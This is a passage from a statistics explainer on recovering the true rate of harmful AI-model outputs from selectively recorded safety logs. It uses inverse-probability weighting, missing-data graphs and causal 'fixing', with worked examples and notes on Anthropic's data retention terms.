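Engineers can also use the scores to correct an overestimate of how well the classifier detects harm. Of the 1,500 harmful outputs in the log, 97% are in the high band, so an engineer who looked only at the log would conclude that the classifier gives almost all harmful outputs a high score. The estimated share among all harmful outputs, logged or not, is 33%. Medical researchers call this kind of error verification bias.

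The score bands must be at least as fine as the score ranges the filter uses to select records. If the filter took its 1,000 low-band records only from the 95,000 outputs that scored just below the middle band, the 0.2% would apply only to those 95,000 and account for 190 harmful outputs. The analyst would have no verdicts on the other 800,000 outputs in the low band.

### Two records that carry 1,790 outputs

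Two records account for the low band's entire contribution, which is 40% of the estimated harm. If reviewers had found one harmful output there instead of two, the estimated harm rate would be 0.355%, and with three it would be 0.534%. If the true share of harmful outputs in the band is 0.2%, about one month in seven will have no harmful low-band records, and the estimate for that month will fall to 0.265%.

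Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, a count of two gives an exact 95% interval of 0.242 to 7.22 for the expected count. Multiplying by 895 gives about 217 to 6,466 harmful outputs in the low band. With the other bands held at their estimates, the harm rate is between 0.29% and 0.91%. The middle band adds much less uncertainty, since its 48 harmful records give an interval of about 885 to 1,591 harmful outputs. The high band adds none, because the filter kept all of it.

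A filter designed to catch harm is therefore an inefficient way to measure how often harm occurs. The 0.444% estimate has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. A simple random sample of 10,000 outputs would contain only about 44 harmful ones, compared with 1,500 in the log, but would give a standard error about half as large.

More data helps here, unlike in the last section. If the operator runs the same filter for a year and gets 24 harmful records from the low band instead of two, that band's interval narrows to about 1,150 to 2,660 harmful outputs a month.

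Grading errors matter most where each record counts for many outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its rules. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the true share is 0.1% and a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items, roughly half of the violations it finds are false. In the low band, a grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would label about two in every 1,000 outputs harmful even if none were. Pinterest's system checks whether a few heavily weighted items dominate an estimate, and when the figure jumps, experts review the most influential items before anyone accepts the change.

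The same weakness appears in medicine. Doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose level of a blood marker, PSA, is above some threshold, so they know little about cancer in men below it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* concluded from simulations that methods of correcting for this kind of selective testing are inadequate when there are few false negatives (people who have the disease despite a negative test). The two harmful records in the low band are false negatives in this sense.

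*Social stress and depression during pregnancy and in the postnatal period* provides an example with two score bands. It screened 714 pregnant British Pakistani women with a questionnaire, and 261 scored high and 453 scored low. Of the 191 high scorers interviewed, 59 were depressed, as were four of the 46 low scorers interviewed. After weighting, those four women represent about 39 of an estimated 120 cases. The weighted rate is 16.8%, whereas 26.6% of the interviewed women were depressed.

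The published 95% interval, 14.1% to 19.6%, is about as narrow as if the researchers had interviewed all 714 women. An interval that allowed for the small number of interviews with low scorers would be roughly twice as wide. Some women also refused an interview or could not be reached. The researchers found that, within each band, women who took part had similar questionnaire scores to those who didn't. That is reassuring, but depressed women may still have been more or less willing to take part than other women with the same score.

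### When the filter never keeps a low score

The formula works only if outputs at every score that occurs have a nonzero chance of being recorded. This condition is called *positivity*. Mohan and Pearl include it in their definition of recoverability because, if a combination of values never appears among the recorded cases, the missing values in unrecorded cases with that combination could be anything.

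Many filters violate positivity by design. A *hard threshold* keeps only outputs that score above some value. Suppose the filter in the example keeps nothing from the low band. The high and middle bands still contribute 1,450 and 1,200 harmful outputs, but the low band could contain anywhere from 0 to 895,000 harmful outputs. The harm rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.265% to about 89.8%, and a longer log would not narrow this range.

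This is slightly better than having no scores, which gave bounds of 0.15% and 99.15%. The analyst can also still estimate the harm rate among outputs above the threshold, where 2,650 of 105,000, or 2.5%, are harmful by the same estimate.

To get a useful upper bound, the analyst has to assume something about the low band. One fairly mild assumption is that low-band outputs are harmful no more often than middle-band ones. That allows at most 10,740 harmful outputs in the low band and brings the upper bound down to 1.34%. The assumption could be wrong if the classifier consistently gives low scores to some kind of harmful output, such as harmful advice in a language it handles badly.

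Treating the low band as harmless gives 0.265%, which leaves out two-fifths of the harm in the full example. Dementia surveys often take a similar shortcut. They screen people with a short test and examine those who do badly, but they rarely examine a sample of those who do well, according to *Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia*, an appraisal of Brazilian surveys. In two of the Brazilian studies, the estimated prevalence almost doubled once the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the screening test.

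Pinterest's system avoids the problem by making an item's chance of selection proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, so even an item with a negligible score can enter the sample. A new item with no score yet gets a stand-in, such as the day's median. For an AI model, keeping a few randomly chosen outputs below the threshold would likewise restore positivity.

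### Ways in which a stored score can mislead

The argument requires the stored score to be the only link between harm and recording. That fails if reviewers see more than the score. If they choose middle-band outputs by skimming the text, and are three times as likely to pick a harmful one as a harmless one, the formula for k from the last section applies inside the band. It lowers the estimated harmful share from 1.2% to 0.4%, and the estimated number of harmful outputs in the band from 1,200 to about 400.

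User deletions have the opposite effect. If users delete half of the harmful low-band outputs and none of the harmless ones before the filter can keep them, the low band contains about 3,570 harmful outputs, and the overall rate is 0.62%. A hidden feature of the conversation that affects both harm and recording can cause errors in either direction.

Some of these problems disappear if the log includes the reason each record was kept. For example, user reports add outputs for reasons unrelated to the score, but if an analyst can identify the outputs that the score rule selected, they can estimate each band's harmful share from those alone.

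If the filter keeps whole chats, one high-scoring output may bring nine low-scoring ones into the log. Those nine come from a chat in which something went wrong, so they may well be harmful more often than other outputs with equally low scores. The relevant score for them is the one that caused the chat to be kept, not their own, and the analyst needs it for every output in every chat.

The stored score must also be the one the filter used. Companies replace their classifiers, and a new one may rescore old traffic and overwrite the old values. Suppose it moves 500 outputs from the high band to the low band, of which 495 are harmless and five are harmful. The log contains all 500 because the old classifier scored them high. The low band now has 1,500 records, seven of them harmful, so the analyst estimates 4,179 harmful outputs in that band. With the old scores, the estimate for the same outputs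 would be 1,795. The overall estimate rises from 0.444% to 0.682%, even though the new classifier is more accurate.

The remedy is to store either the original score and the version of the classifier that produced it, or the recording probability itself. Dobi and colleagues save the cut-off from each day's random draw so that they can later work out roughly how likely each item was to be sampled.

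Finally, the operator may store scores only for the outputs it keeps. The analyst then knows the harmful share in each band but not how the 990,000 dropped outputs divide among the bands. The harm rate could be anywhere from 0.35%, if they all belonged to the low band, to 28.9%, if they all belonged to the high band. If the analyst also knows that the filter kept every high-band output, the upper limit falls to about 1.3%.

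Known recording probabilities would solve this problem too. If each middle-band record is stored with its 4% chance of selection, the analyst can count it 25 times without needing the scores of the dropped outputs. This works only if the operator set the probabilities in advance. Otherwise, the operator would have to estimate them from the scores it discarded.

### Anthropic's retention terms

In the 2024 version of its published terms, Anthropic committed unconditionally to keeping the scores from its safety classifiers for seven years "for all products". Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* has almost the same sentence. Taken literally, it covers every score, whether or not the classifier flagged anything. Prompts and outputs had much shorter limits. For consumer products, Anthropic would automatically delete them from its back-end systems within 90 days, unless a classifier flagged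 them or another exception applied. These terms are close to what the formula requires, which is scores for everything and text for a selection.

The current consumer terms are narrower. Anthropic now commits to keeping classification scores for up to seven years "if your chat or session is flagged" by its automated systems as violating its usage policy. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same condition for business customers. The consumer terms have included this condition since at least October 2025.

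Anthropic does not specify in its current terms whether it keeps the scores of unflagged chats, for how long, or whether it deletes them along with the chat. The terms do allow it to keep personal data for as long as is reasonably necessary, and to anonymise data for research or statistics and keep it for longer. The formula needs only a count of how many outputs received each score, which need not identify anyone. An outsider can't tell from the terms whether Anthropic has such a count.

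Even with every score, the analyst would need verdicts on some unflagged outputs. If only flagged chats were left to review, the flag would act as a hard threshold. Some unflagged chats are kept longer, because Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if users allow it to train on them. Whether a chat is recorded then depends on the user's consent as well as the score, so the analyst would also have to assume that, at a given score, consenting users receive harmful outputs as often as others do.

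Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, Anthropic stores all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations with which it had previously agreed to store nothing. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them, but certain triggers, such as an automated flag, can open a conversation to human review. An unflagged output may therefore be stored for 30 days without a verdict on whether it is harmful. An automated grader could supply one during that time, if Anthropic allowed it.

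Business customers can now store the text themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system in which automated monitors analyse data in the customer's own cloud storage and send any flags to the customer, with no need for review by Anthropic staff. The system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. To estimate a harm rate across all customers, an analyst would therefore have to ask each customer for verdicts on both flagged and unflagged outputs, and for the scores or recording probabilities needed to weight those verdicts.

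## Can the rate be recovered when recording is not random?

The rate can be recovered for some graphs. The stored score solved the problem in the last section because the log contained it for every output. Often the log is missing some values of the variable that affects recording, so the data are missing not at random. The harm rate may still be recoverable if the log holds a second verdict, also incomplete, because we can use each verdict to learn how the filter treated the other.

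### Two incomplete verdicts

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs and reviewers can give two verdicts on each. Let X₁ be the harm verdict on the output, which earlier examples called Y. Let X₂ be 1 if the prompt was malicious (the user was trying to obtain something harmful) and 0 otherwise. R₁ and R₂ indicate whether X₁ and X₂ were recorded.

Two separate systems choose what the reviewers see. An abuse monitor looks for signs of malicious users and sends the outputs those users received to the output reviewers. It sends 80% of the outputs that had a malicious prompt and 10% of the others. A complaints desk follows up signs of harm and sends the relevant prompts to the prompt reviewers. It sends the prompts for 90% of harmful outputs and 20% of harmless ones. The graph therefore contains X₂ → R₁ and X₁ → R₂. It also contains X₂ → X₁, because malicious prompts lead to harmful outputs more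 often than other prompts do. No arrow joins R₁ and R₂.

| Output | Prompt | True number | Chance that the log has both verdicts | Rows with both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Malicious | 400 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 288 |
| Harmful | Not malicious | 100 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 9 |
| Harmless | Malicious | 1,600 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 256 |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 97,900 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | 1,958 |
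| **All** | | **100,000** | | **2,511** |

The true harm rate is 0.5%, but the analyst can't see the column of true numbers. In the 2,511 complete rows, 297 outputs are harmful, or 11.8%. The log also has verdicts for some outputs whose prompts have no verdict. Counting every output verdict gives 330 harmful outputs out of 11,400, or 2.9%, which is still almost six times the true rate.

These data are missing not at random because the chance of having an output verdict depends on X₂, and the log lacks X₂ for about 80% of outputs. Under Nabi and colleagues' graphical test, data are missing not at random if any arrow runs from the true value of a partly recorded variable to a recording indicator. This graph has two such arrows.

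The log has verdicts for 66% of harmful outputs and only 11% of harmless ones, even though no arrow runs from X₁ to R₁. The difference arises because malicious prompts make both harm and review more likely. An analyst with only the output verdicts could not recover the harm rate, for the same reason that nobody could tell World A from World B.

The method from the last section, which estimates the share of harmful outputs separately for each prompt verdict, also fails here. Of the 544 complete rows with a malicious prompt, 288 (53%) have a harmful output, while the true share is 20%. The estimate is too high because it can only use rows with a prompt verdict, and the complaints desk obtained those verdicts mostly for harmful outputs.

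Mohan and colleagues call this situation a deadlock. X₁ is independent of R₁ only given X₂, and X₂ is independent of R₂ only given X₁, but both X₁ and X₂ have missing values.

### Reading each recording probability from the other verdict

The way out is to estimate the recording probabilities first. Take the chance that the log has an output verdict, given a malicious prompt. Once X₂ is fixed, R₁ and R₂ are independent, because the only open path between them runs through X₂. The analyst can therefore restrict attention to outputs that have a prompt verdict without changing the probability:

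P(R₁=1 | X₂) = P(R₁=1 | X₂, R₂=1)

The log contains everything on the right-hand side. Reviewers judged 680 prompts malicious, and 544 of those (80%) have an output verdict. They judged 19,670 prompts not malicious, and 1,967 of those (10%) have an output verdict.

The same argument works in reverse. Reviewers judged 330 outputs harmful, and 297 of these (90%) have a prompt verdict. They judged 11,070 harmless, and 2,214 of these (20%) have one. The analyst has now found all four settings of the two systems from the log.

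The complaints desk skews the sample of 680 malicious prompts heavily toward harmful outputs, which 360 of the prompts produced. This doesn't bias the estimate of 80%, because the abuse monitor picks up harmful and harmless outputs from malicious prompts at the same rate.

The rest is division. The number of complete rows of each kind equals the true number multiplied by the chance of having both verdicts. Because neither system affects the other, that chance is the product of the two recording probabilities:

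P(X₁, X₂) = P(X₁, X₂, R₁=1, R₂=1) / [P(R₁=1 | X₂, R₂=1) × P(R₂=1 | X₁, R₁=1)]

Dividing 288 by 0.72 gives 400, and 9 by 0.09 gives 100. There were therefore 500 harmful outputs. The other two kinds come to 256/0.16 = 1,600 and 1,958/0.02 = 97,900. The total is 100,000 and the harm rate is exactly 0.5%. (The counts in the example match the probabilities perfectly. Real ones would vary by chance.)

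Mohan and colleagues published this solution in 2013. The opening example in Guo and Nabi's *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (2026) uses the same graph.

The analyst has to estimate both recording probabilities from the original log and divide by both at once. If the analyst corrected for the complaints desk first, the corrected data could not show how often the abuse monitor misses outputs. That correction depends on whether each output was harmful, so it can be made only for outputs with an output verdict, which excludes every output the monitor missed. Nabi and colleagues describe this as selection bias that the first correction creates.

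### Where the 500 harmful outputs are

Filling in the missing verdicts gives the same answer. For 136 outputs, the log records a malicious prompt but no output verdict. The abuse monitor missed them for reasons unrelated to harm, so they should be harmful as often as the 544 malicious-prompt outputs it picked up. Of those 544, 53% were harmful, which implies 72 harmful outputs among the 136. The same reasoning gives another 81 among the outputs without verdicts whose prompts were recorded as not malicious, for a total of 153.

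| Verdicts in the log | Outputs | Harmful | How the analyst knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,511 | 297 | Counts them |
| Output only | 8,889 | 33 | Counts them |
| Prompt only | 17,839 | 153 | Infers from complete rows |
| Neither | 70,761 | 17 | Infers from both recording probabilities |
| **All** | **100,000** | **500** | |

The complaints desk selected both the 136 and the 544, so 53% is the right figure for filling in the 136 gaps, even though it was the wrong estimate of how often malicious prompts lead to harmful outputs.

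The figure of 17 harmful outputs with neither verdict follows from the recording probabilities. The complaints desk misses 10% of harmful outputs, and the abuse monitor misses 20% of outputs with a malicious prompt, so both miss 2% of the 400 harmful outputs with a malicious prompt, or eight outputs. The abuse monitor misses 90% of the 100 harmful outputs with an innocent prompt, so both miss 9% of these, or nine outputs.

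The division in the formula does not use the 70,761 outputs that have neither verdict, so the harm rate would be the same if the log did not count them. Counting them is still useful for checking the assumptions.

The estimate is also reasonably precise. If outputs behave like independent draws, its standard error is about 0.04 percentage points, compared with about 0.07 for a simple random sample of 11,400 output verdicts. Most of the uncertainty comes from the nine complete rows with a harmful output and an innocent prompt, each of which represents about 11 outputs.

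### Assumptions about the logging pipeline

The calculation is only as good as the missing arrows, and each of them is a claim about how the company's systems work.

Leaving out the arrow X₁ → R₁ assumes that, among outputs whose prompts were equally malicious, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to have an output verdict in the data. If the company's lawyers withheld half of the verdicts that find harm, the same calculation would give a harm rate of about 0.32% instead of 0.5%. Leaving out X₂ → R₂ makes the corresponding assumption about prompts, which would be false if users deleted their malicious prompts before anyone could review them.

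The missing arrows between R₁ and R₂ mean that obtaining one verdict does not make obtaining the other more or less likely. This assumption could easily fail in practice, because a reviewer who opens a conversation to judge the output can also see the prompt and may record a verdict on both. Even one arrow between R₁ and R₂ can make it impossible to recover the rate.

The dependence is stricter when reviewers judge an output only after someone has judged its prompt. Every output verdict then comes with a prompt verdict, so the log can't show how the chance of a prompt verdict depends on harm. *Monotone Missing Data* (2024) examines such cases, where one value is always missing if another is. According to the paper, they violate the positivity condition that many recovery results require, because some combinations of recorded and missing values never occur.

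The graph also has no hidden common causes. This may be the hardest condition to satisfy, since a yes-or-no verdict on a prompt leaves out a lot. For example, blatant malicious prompts may be easier for the abuse monitor to spot than subtle ones, and also more likely to produce harmful outputs. Harm and recording would then remain related even among malicious prompts, and the estimated harm rate would be too high. A more detailed prompt verdict, such as a five-point scale, could reduce this problem. The formula works the same way with five values as with two, though it needs enough complete rows for each.

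Both systems must respond to the actual properties of the prompt or output, not to the logged verdict. If the complaints desk looked up the output verdict before deciding which prompts to send for review, its choices would depend on R₁ and the logged value X₁\*, which would change the graph and require a different calculation.

### Families of recoverable models

The two-verdict example is the smallest case of what Nabi and colleagues call *block-parallel* models. In these models, whether a variable is recorded may depend on the true values of all the others, but not on its own value or on whether the others are recorded. Their illustration is a pair of criminal defendants. Neither can be legally forced to testify against themselves, but prosecutors can offer either one a plea deal to testify against the other. What the court learns about one defendant's crime therefore depends on how serious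 the other's was.

Suppose no arrows join the recording indicators and no hidden variable influences them. Mohan and colleagues proved that, for any number of variables, the joint distribution of the true values is then recoverable if and only if no variable influences its own recording. Bhattacharya, Nabi and colleagues (2019) work through a three-variable version in *Identification In Missing Data Models Represented By Directed Acyclic Graphs*. The analyst estimates each recording probability from rows where the other two variables are recorded, then divides by all three probabilities at once. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) applies the 2013 formula to a harder task, learning the causal graph of the variables themselves from incomplete data.

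The *no-self-censoring* model is broader. It assumes only that each variable is independent of its own recording indicator given all the other variables and all the other indicators. Sadinle and Reiter (2016), in *Itemwise conditionally independent nonresponse modeling for incomplete multivariate data*, call the same assumption itemwise conditionally independent nonresponse. They note that a variable and its indicator may still be related overall, as harm and R₁ are in the example.

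This model lets the recording indicators be related to each other, which a block-parallel model does not. With two verdicts, having one may make having the other more or less likely, as long as the odds ratio between R₁ and R₂ is the same for every kind of output. An arrow from R₂ to R₁ does not generally meet this condition. In *Semiparametric Inference for Non-monotone Missing-Not-at-Random Data*, Malinsky, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) draw the relationship as a line without an arrowhead and note that block-parallel models are a special case.

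The two models differ in how they treat the 70,761 outputs with neither verdict. In the block-parallel model, the other three groups determine how large this group must be. The no-self-censoring model can fit any number of these outputs and uses the other groups only to estimate what share of them is harmful. If the log had 80,000 such outputs, the model would estimate that 19 were harmful, and the data would give no reason to reject the model.

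The *permutation* model, which Robins introduced in 1997, orders the variables. Whether each variable is recorded may depend on which earlier variables were recorded, on their recorded values, and on the true values of later variables. It may not depend on the variable's own value or on the unrecorded values of earlier ones.

Nabi and colleagues give an example in which a reform school offers HIV tests and 30% of pupils accept. Researchers then learn about pupils' risks and fears by reading the counselling files of 50% of pupils who tested positive, 60% of those who tested negative and 20% of those with no test. These sampling rates depend only on what is on record, so the researchers know that the sampling part of the model is correct. They still have to assume that pupils with the same risks and fears were equally likely to accept a test whether or not they had HIV.

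A company could copy this design by choosing prompts for review at fixed rates that depend on whether the output is logged as harmful, logged as harmless, or has no verdict. It would then know how R₂ works and would need assumptions only about R₁. The analyst would correct for the two recording steps in turn, starting with the prompt reviews.

Robins (2015), in *Non-ignorable Missing Data*, considered the permutation model unrealistic for studies that measure the same people repeatedly, because under that model, whether the last measurement is recorded can't depend on anything unrecorded. This restriction is easier to defend in a review pipeline, where the company can require the last team to select its cases using only the log.

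None of these families lets a variable directly influence whether it is recorded, but *A self-censoring model for multivariate nonignorable nonmonotone missing data* (2022) describes such influence as common in practice. The choice of model can also change the answer considerably. Sadinle and Reiter analysed a survey from the four weeks before Slovenia's 1990 vote on independence, treating "don't know" as a missing answer. Their model gave quite different estimates from one that ignored why answers were missing, and from a third that made another assumption about why. Each model came close to either the share of people who stayed at home or the share who turned out and voted for independence, but none matched both. The referendum result is an imperfect test of the estimates, because support for independence was rising during the survey.

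## What do ID-style manipulations do, step by step?

The two-verdict calculation divided the complete rows of the log by their recording probabilities. This technique comes from causal inference, where researchers divide by probabilities to estimate what would happen under different conditions, for example how often a model would produce harmful outputs if every chat carried a certain safety instruction. The *ID algorithm* (short for identification) determines whether such a quantity can be calculated from data on what actually happened. Researchers who study missing data have borrowed its steps but have also had to add new ones.

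### The ID algorithm and fixing

Suppose a company adds a safety instruction to 80% of its medical chats and 10% of its other chats. Out of 1,000 chats, 200 are medical, so 160 medical chats and 80 others carry the instruction. Harmful outputs appear in 16 of those medical chats and 4 of the others, or 8.3% of the chats with the instruction. To estimate the rate if every chat carried it, we divide each count of harmful chats by the chance that a chat of that kind got the instruction. This gives 16/0.8 + 4/0.1 = 60 harmful chats out of 1,000, or 6%.

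The calculation is right if the topic is the only thing that influences both the instruction and harm. The division corresponds to erasing the arrow from the topic to the instruction in the graph, because in the imagined world every chat gets the instruction whatever its topic.

Hidden causes make the problem harder. In 2002, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published a general algorithm for graphs with hidden variables. Other researchers proved in 2006 that it is complete, meaning that when it fails, no other method can get the answer from the same graph and data. Bhattacharya and colleagues use a later restatement that uses a single operation called *fixing*. To fix a variable, the analyst erases every arrow into it and divides the distribution by the variable's probability given everything it does not influence. The analyst can do this unless some other variable is both downstream of it and linked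 to it by a chain of double-headed arrows, which represent hidden common causes.

For example, staff might add the instruction when a customer seems hostile. If hostility also leads to harmful outputs and nobody records it, the analyst can't fix the instruction, because harm is downstream of it and shares a hidden cause with it. But if the instruction works only by making the model ask a clarifying question first, the log shows whether it asked, and hostility doesn't directly affect whether it asks, the analyst can start by fixing the clarifying question. This removes the arrow from the instruction to the question. Harm is then no longer downstream of the instruction, so the analyst can fix the instruction next.

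The ID algorithm splits a causal question into pieces, looks for a valid order of fixing for each piece, and multiplies the results. If several orders are valid for a piece, they all give the same result.

### "Always record this" as an intervention

The same operation applies to a filtered log if we treat the recording indicator R as something an operator could set. The true verdict X is then the value the log would show if the operator set R to 1. Nabi and colleagues point out that this is simpler in one way than an ordinary causal problem. A patient has one outcome with a drug and another without it, and both matter. An unrecorded verdict always appears as a blank, so the only unknown is X.

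The analogy requires that recording an output does not change it. This assumption would fail if users knew which chats the company stored and asked for different things in them.

Suppose each output has several partly recorded properties, X₁ to X_K, with indicators R₁ to R_K. The identity for the target law, the distribution of the true values, then becomes

P(X₁, …, X_K) = P(X₁, …, X_K, all R = 1) / P(all R = 1 | X₁, …, X_K)

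The analyst gets the numerator from the complete rows. If no hidden variable influences the indicators, the denominator is the product of each indicator's recording probability given its *parents* (the variables with arrows into it). The analyst needs each probability only for the case where all the other indicators equal 1.

A parent may itself have missing values. Fixing can help with this because forcing one indicator to 1 doesn't change how the others respond to their parents. If reviewers judge half of the outputs whose prompts are on file, they would still judge half of the outputs in an imagined world where every prompt was on file. The analyst can therefore work out a recording probability in whichever imagined world makes that easiest.

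### When harm affects its own recording through a logged step

Suppose a complaints desk saves the prompts of 90% of harmful outputs and 20% of harmless ones. Reviewers then judge 50% of the outputs that have a saved prompt, but only 5% of the rest, because an output is hard to judge without its prompt. Let X₁ be the harm verdict, and let R₁ and R₂ indicate whether the log contains the verdict and the prompt, respectively. The graph contains X₁ → R₂ → R₁. Guo and Nabi use these arrows to introduce their own method.

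With 1,000,000 outputs, the log looks like this:

| Prompt | Outputs | Judged harmful | Judged harmless | Share judged | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 203,500 | 2,250 | 99,500 | 50% | 4,500 |
| Not kept | 796,500 | 25 | 39,800 | 5% | 500 |
| **All** | **1,000,000** | **2,275** | **139,300** | **14.2%** | **5,000** |

Among the judged outputs, 1.61% are harmful. To fix R₁, the analyst divides each count by the share judged in its row. This gives 2,250/0.5 = 4,500 harmful outputs with a saved prompt and 25/0.05 = 500 without one, so the harm rate is 0.5%.

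Harm affects whether the log records a verdict here, with verdicts for 45.5% of harmful outputs and 14% of harmless ones. But this effect passes entirely through R₂, which is always known because the log shows whether it holds a prompt. For the harm rate alone, this formula is the same as the one for a stored score, with R₂ in place of the score.

The result depends on harm not affecting R₁ in any other way. If, for a given prompt status, reviewers were twice as likely to judge an output when it was harmful as when it was harmless, the same calculation would give 0.98%.

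Fixing becomes more useful when the analyst also wants to know how many prompts were malicious (X₂). Estimating this requires the probability that the complaints desk saved a prompt, given whether the output was harmful. Among outputs judged harmful, 2,250 of 2,275 (98.9%) have a saved prompt. This is higher than the true share of 90% because outputs with saved prompts are more likely to be judged. Fixing R₁ changes the counts to 4,500 of 5,000, which gives the correct 90%. For harmless outputs, it lowers the share from 71.4% to the correct 20%.

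Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,250 complete rows with a harmful output have a malicious prompt, and so do 1,990 of the 99,500 complete rows with a harmless output. Malicious prompts then make up 3.7% of the complete rows. Dividing each count by its two recording probabilities gives 1,800/(0.5 × 0.9) + 1,990/(0.5 × 0.2) = 23,900 malicious prompts, or 2.4% of all outputs. This assumes that the complaints desk responds to the output and not to the prompt.

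### Fixing can throw away the rows needed next

In an ordinary causal problem, the analyst can usually see every variable used in a division. With missing data, a division can create selection bias. If the recording probability for R₁ depends on X₂, the analyst can divide by it only in rows where R₂ = 1, and can then no longer measure how often R₂ equals 1. This would have happened in the two-verdict example if the analyst had corrected for the complaints desk first. The causal algorithm is therefore not enough for missing data.

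Bhattacharya and colleagues show through a series of graphs how an analyst can avoid the problem. In the easiest graphs, the analyst can fix the indicators one after another, in what is called a *total order*. Suppose reviewers judge the first three replies in each chat. They judge the first reply in a random selection of chats. Whether they judge the second depends on whether they judged the first and whether it was harmful, and whether they judge the third depends on the same facts about both earlier replies. The three probabilities are then:

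- P(R₁ = 1), the share of all chats whose first reply has a verdict
- P(R₂ = 1 | X₁, R₁ = 1), which comes from chats where the log has the first verdict
- P(R₃ = 1 | X₁, X₂, R₁ = 1, R₂ = 1), which comes from chats where it has the first two

Each step makes visible the verdict that the next one needs.

Guo and Nabi analyse a survey of 11,708 Finnish university students that has the same structure with two questions. In their model, whether a student answered the question about student loans is unrelated to the student's finances, but whether they also answered a question about income from work may depend on their loans. The loan question was answered by 85.3% of students. Among them, the share who also answered the work question was 90.2%, 96.9% or 99.5%, depending on how much loans had funded their studies. A complete response from the group with the lowest share therefore counts as 1/(0.853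 × 0.902) = 1.30 students, and one from the group with the highest share counts as 1.18.

Students who skipped the loan question were much less likely to answer the work question. About 60% of them answered it, according to the survey's overall response rates. Nobody can tell how that rate varied with their loans, but this does not matter for the target law, because the identity uses each recording probability only where the other indicators equal 1.

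Other graphs allow no total order. In the graph with an abuse monitor and a complaints desk, for example, the analyst had to divide by both recording probabilities at once, which Bhattacharya and colleagues call fixing *in parallel*.

### A graph that needs a partial order

Some graphs defeat both approaches. Suppose a company keeps three kinds of verdict: whether the output was harmful (X₁), whether the prompt was malicious (X₂) and whether the user's account is abusive (X₃). The recording process has four arrows:

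- X₃ → R₁: reviewers judge outputs from abusive accounts more often.
- X₂ → R₃: malicious prompts lead to investigations of accounts.
- X₁ → R₂: reviewers judge the prompts of harmful outputs more often.
- R₃ → R₂: reviewers also judge prompts more often when someone has investigated the account.

The analyst can find two of the recording probabilities directly. R₁ depends only on X₃, and investigating an account has no further effect on it, so

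P(R₁ = 1 | X₃) = P(R₁ = 1 | X₃, R₃ = 1)

Similarly, once X₁ and R₃ are held constant, R₁ carries no information about R₂:

P(R₂ = 1 | X₁, R₃) = P(R₂ = 1 | X₁, R₃, R₁ = 1)

The remaining probability, P(R₃ = 1 | X₂), is harder to find because the log shows X₂ only where R₂ = 1. Investigating an account makes R₂ = 1 more likely, so accounts with a known prompt verdict have been investigated more often than accounts in general. The analyst therefore has to fix R₂ first.

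Here are some invented numbers for outputs that have a verdict and whose prompts reviewers judged malicious:

| Output | Account | Chance of a prompt verdict | Rows in the log | Rows after fixing R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Investigated | 90% | 540 | 600 |
| Harmful | Not investigated | 50% | 200 | 400 |
| Harmless | Investigated | 50% | 600 | 1,200 |
| Harmless | Not investigated | 10% | 80 | 800 |

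In the log, 1,140 of the 1,420 rows (80%) have an investigated account. After the analyst fixes R₂, 1,800 of 3,000 do (60%), which is the correct value of P(R₃ = 1 | X₂) for malicious prompts.

Fixing R₂ left only rows where R₁ = 1, because the analyst had to see X₁. But once X₂ is held constant, R₃ does not depend on R₁, so the 60% applies to all outputs with malicious prompts. With all three probabilities known, the analyst returns to the complete rows of the original log and divides by the product of those probabilities.

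The solution follows a *partial order*, in which R₂ is fixed before R₃ and R₁ has no set order relative to either. A total order would not have worked, because fixing R₁ first leaves only rows where R₃ = 1, and fixing R₂ first leaves only rows where R₁ = 1. In each case, the analyst can no longer measure an indicator that still needs fixing. Fixing all three in parallel fails too, because P(R₃ = 1 | X₂) is not available in the original log.

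Bhattacharya and colleagues also give a simple test for when such an order exists. The target law is recoverable if, whenever an indicator depends on a property's true value, that property's own indicator doesn't influence it, either directly or through other indicators. An indicator counts as influencing itself, so the test rules out self-censoring. The analyst then finds each indicator's recording probability by first fixing the indicators downstream of it. The graph with three verdicts and the chain with the complaints desk both pass the test. The Finnish survey fails it, because whether a student answers the work question depends both on the student's loans and on whether the student answered the loan question. Its target law is still recoverable, so failing the test doesn't show that a target law is unrecoverable.

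### Hiding a variable and fixing several at once

Sometimes the analyst has to ignore data to make progress. In another graph from Bhattacharya and colleagues, R₁ depends on X₂, R₂ depends on X₁, X₃ and R₁, and R₃ depends on X₂ and R₁. To find P(R₁ = 1 | X₂), the analyst needs to make X₂ visible by fixing R₂. But the probability for R₂ depends on X₁, which the log shows only where R₁ = 1, so fixing R₂ removes every row where R₁ = 0.

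The remedy is to delete X₁ from the data and treat it as a hidden variable. In the version that Nabi and colleagues work through, the probability that R₂ = 1, averaged over the deleted values of X₁, then depends only on R₁ and X₃. The analyst can divide by this average without losing the rows where R₁ = 0. After also fixing R₃ in parallel, the analyst can see how R₁ depends on X₂. Nabi and colleagues call the average a *pseudo-propensity score* because it doesn't describe how the recording system works. It is used only to find the probability for R₁. The final division uses the real probability for R₂, which also depends on X₁.

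In a graph with four partly recorded variables, Bhattacharya and colleagues find that fixing two indicators one at a time, in either order, makes the data needed for another indicator unusable. Hiding two of the true values and fixing the two indicators together avoids this. In another graph, the analyst has to fix not only the indicators but also one of the true values, after it has become visible.

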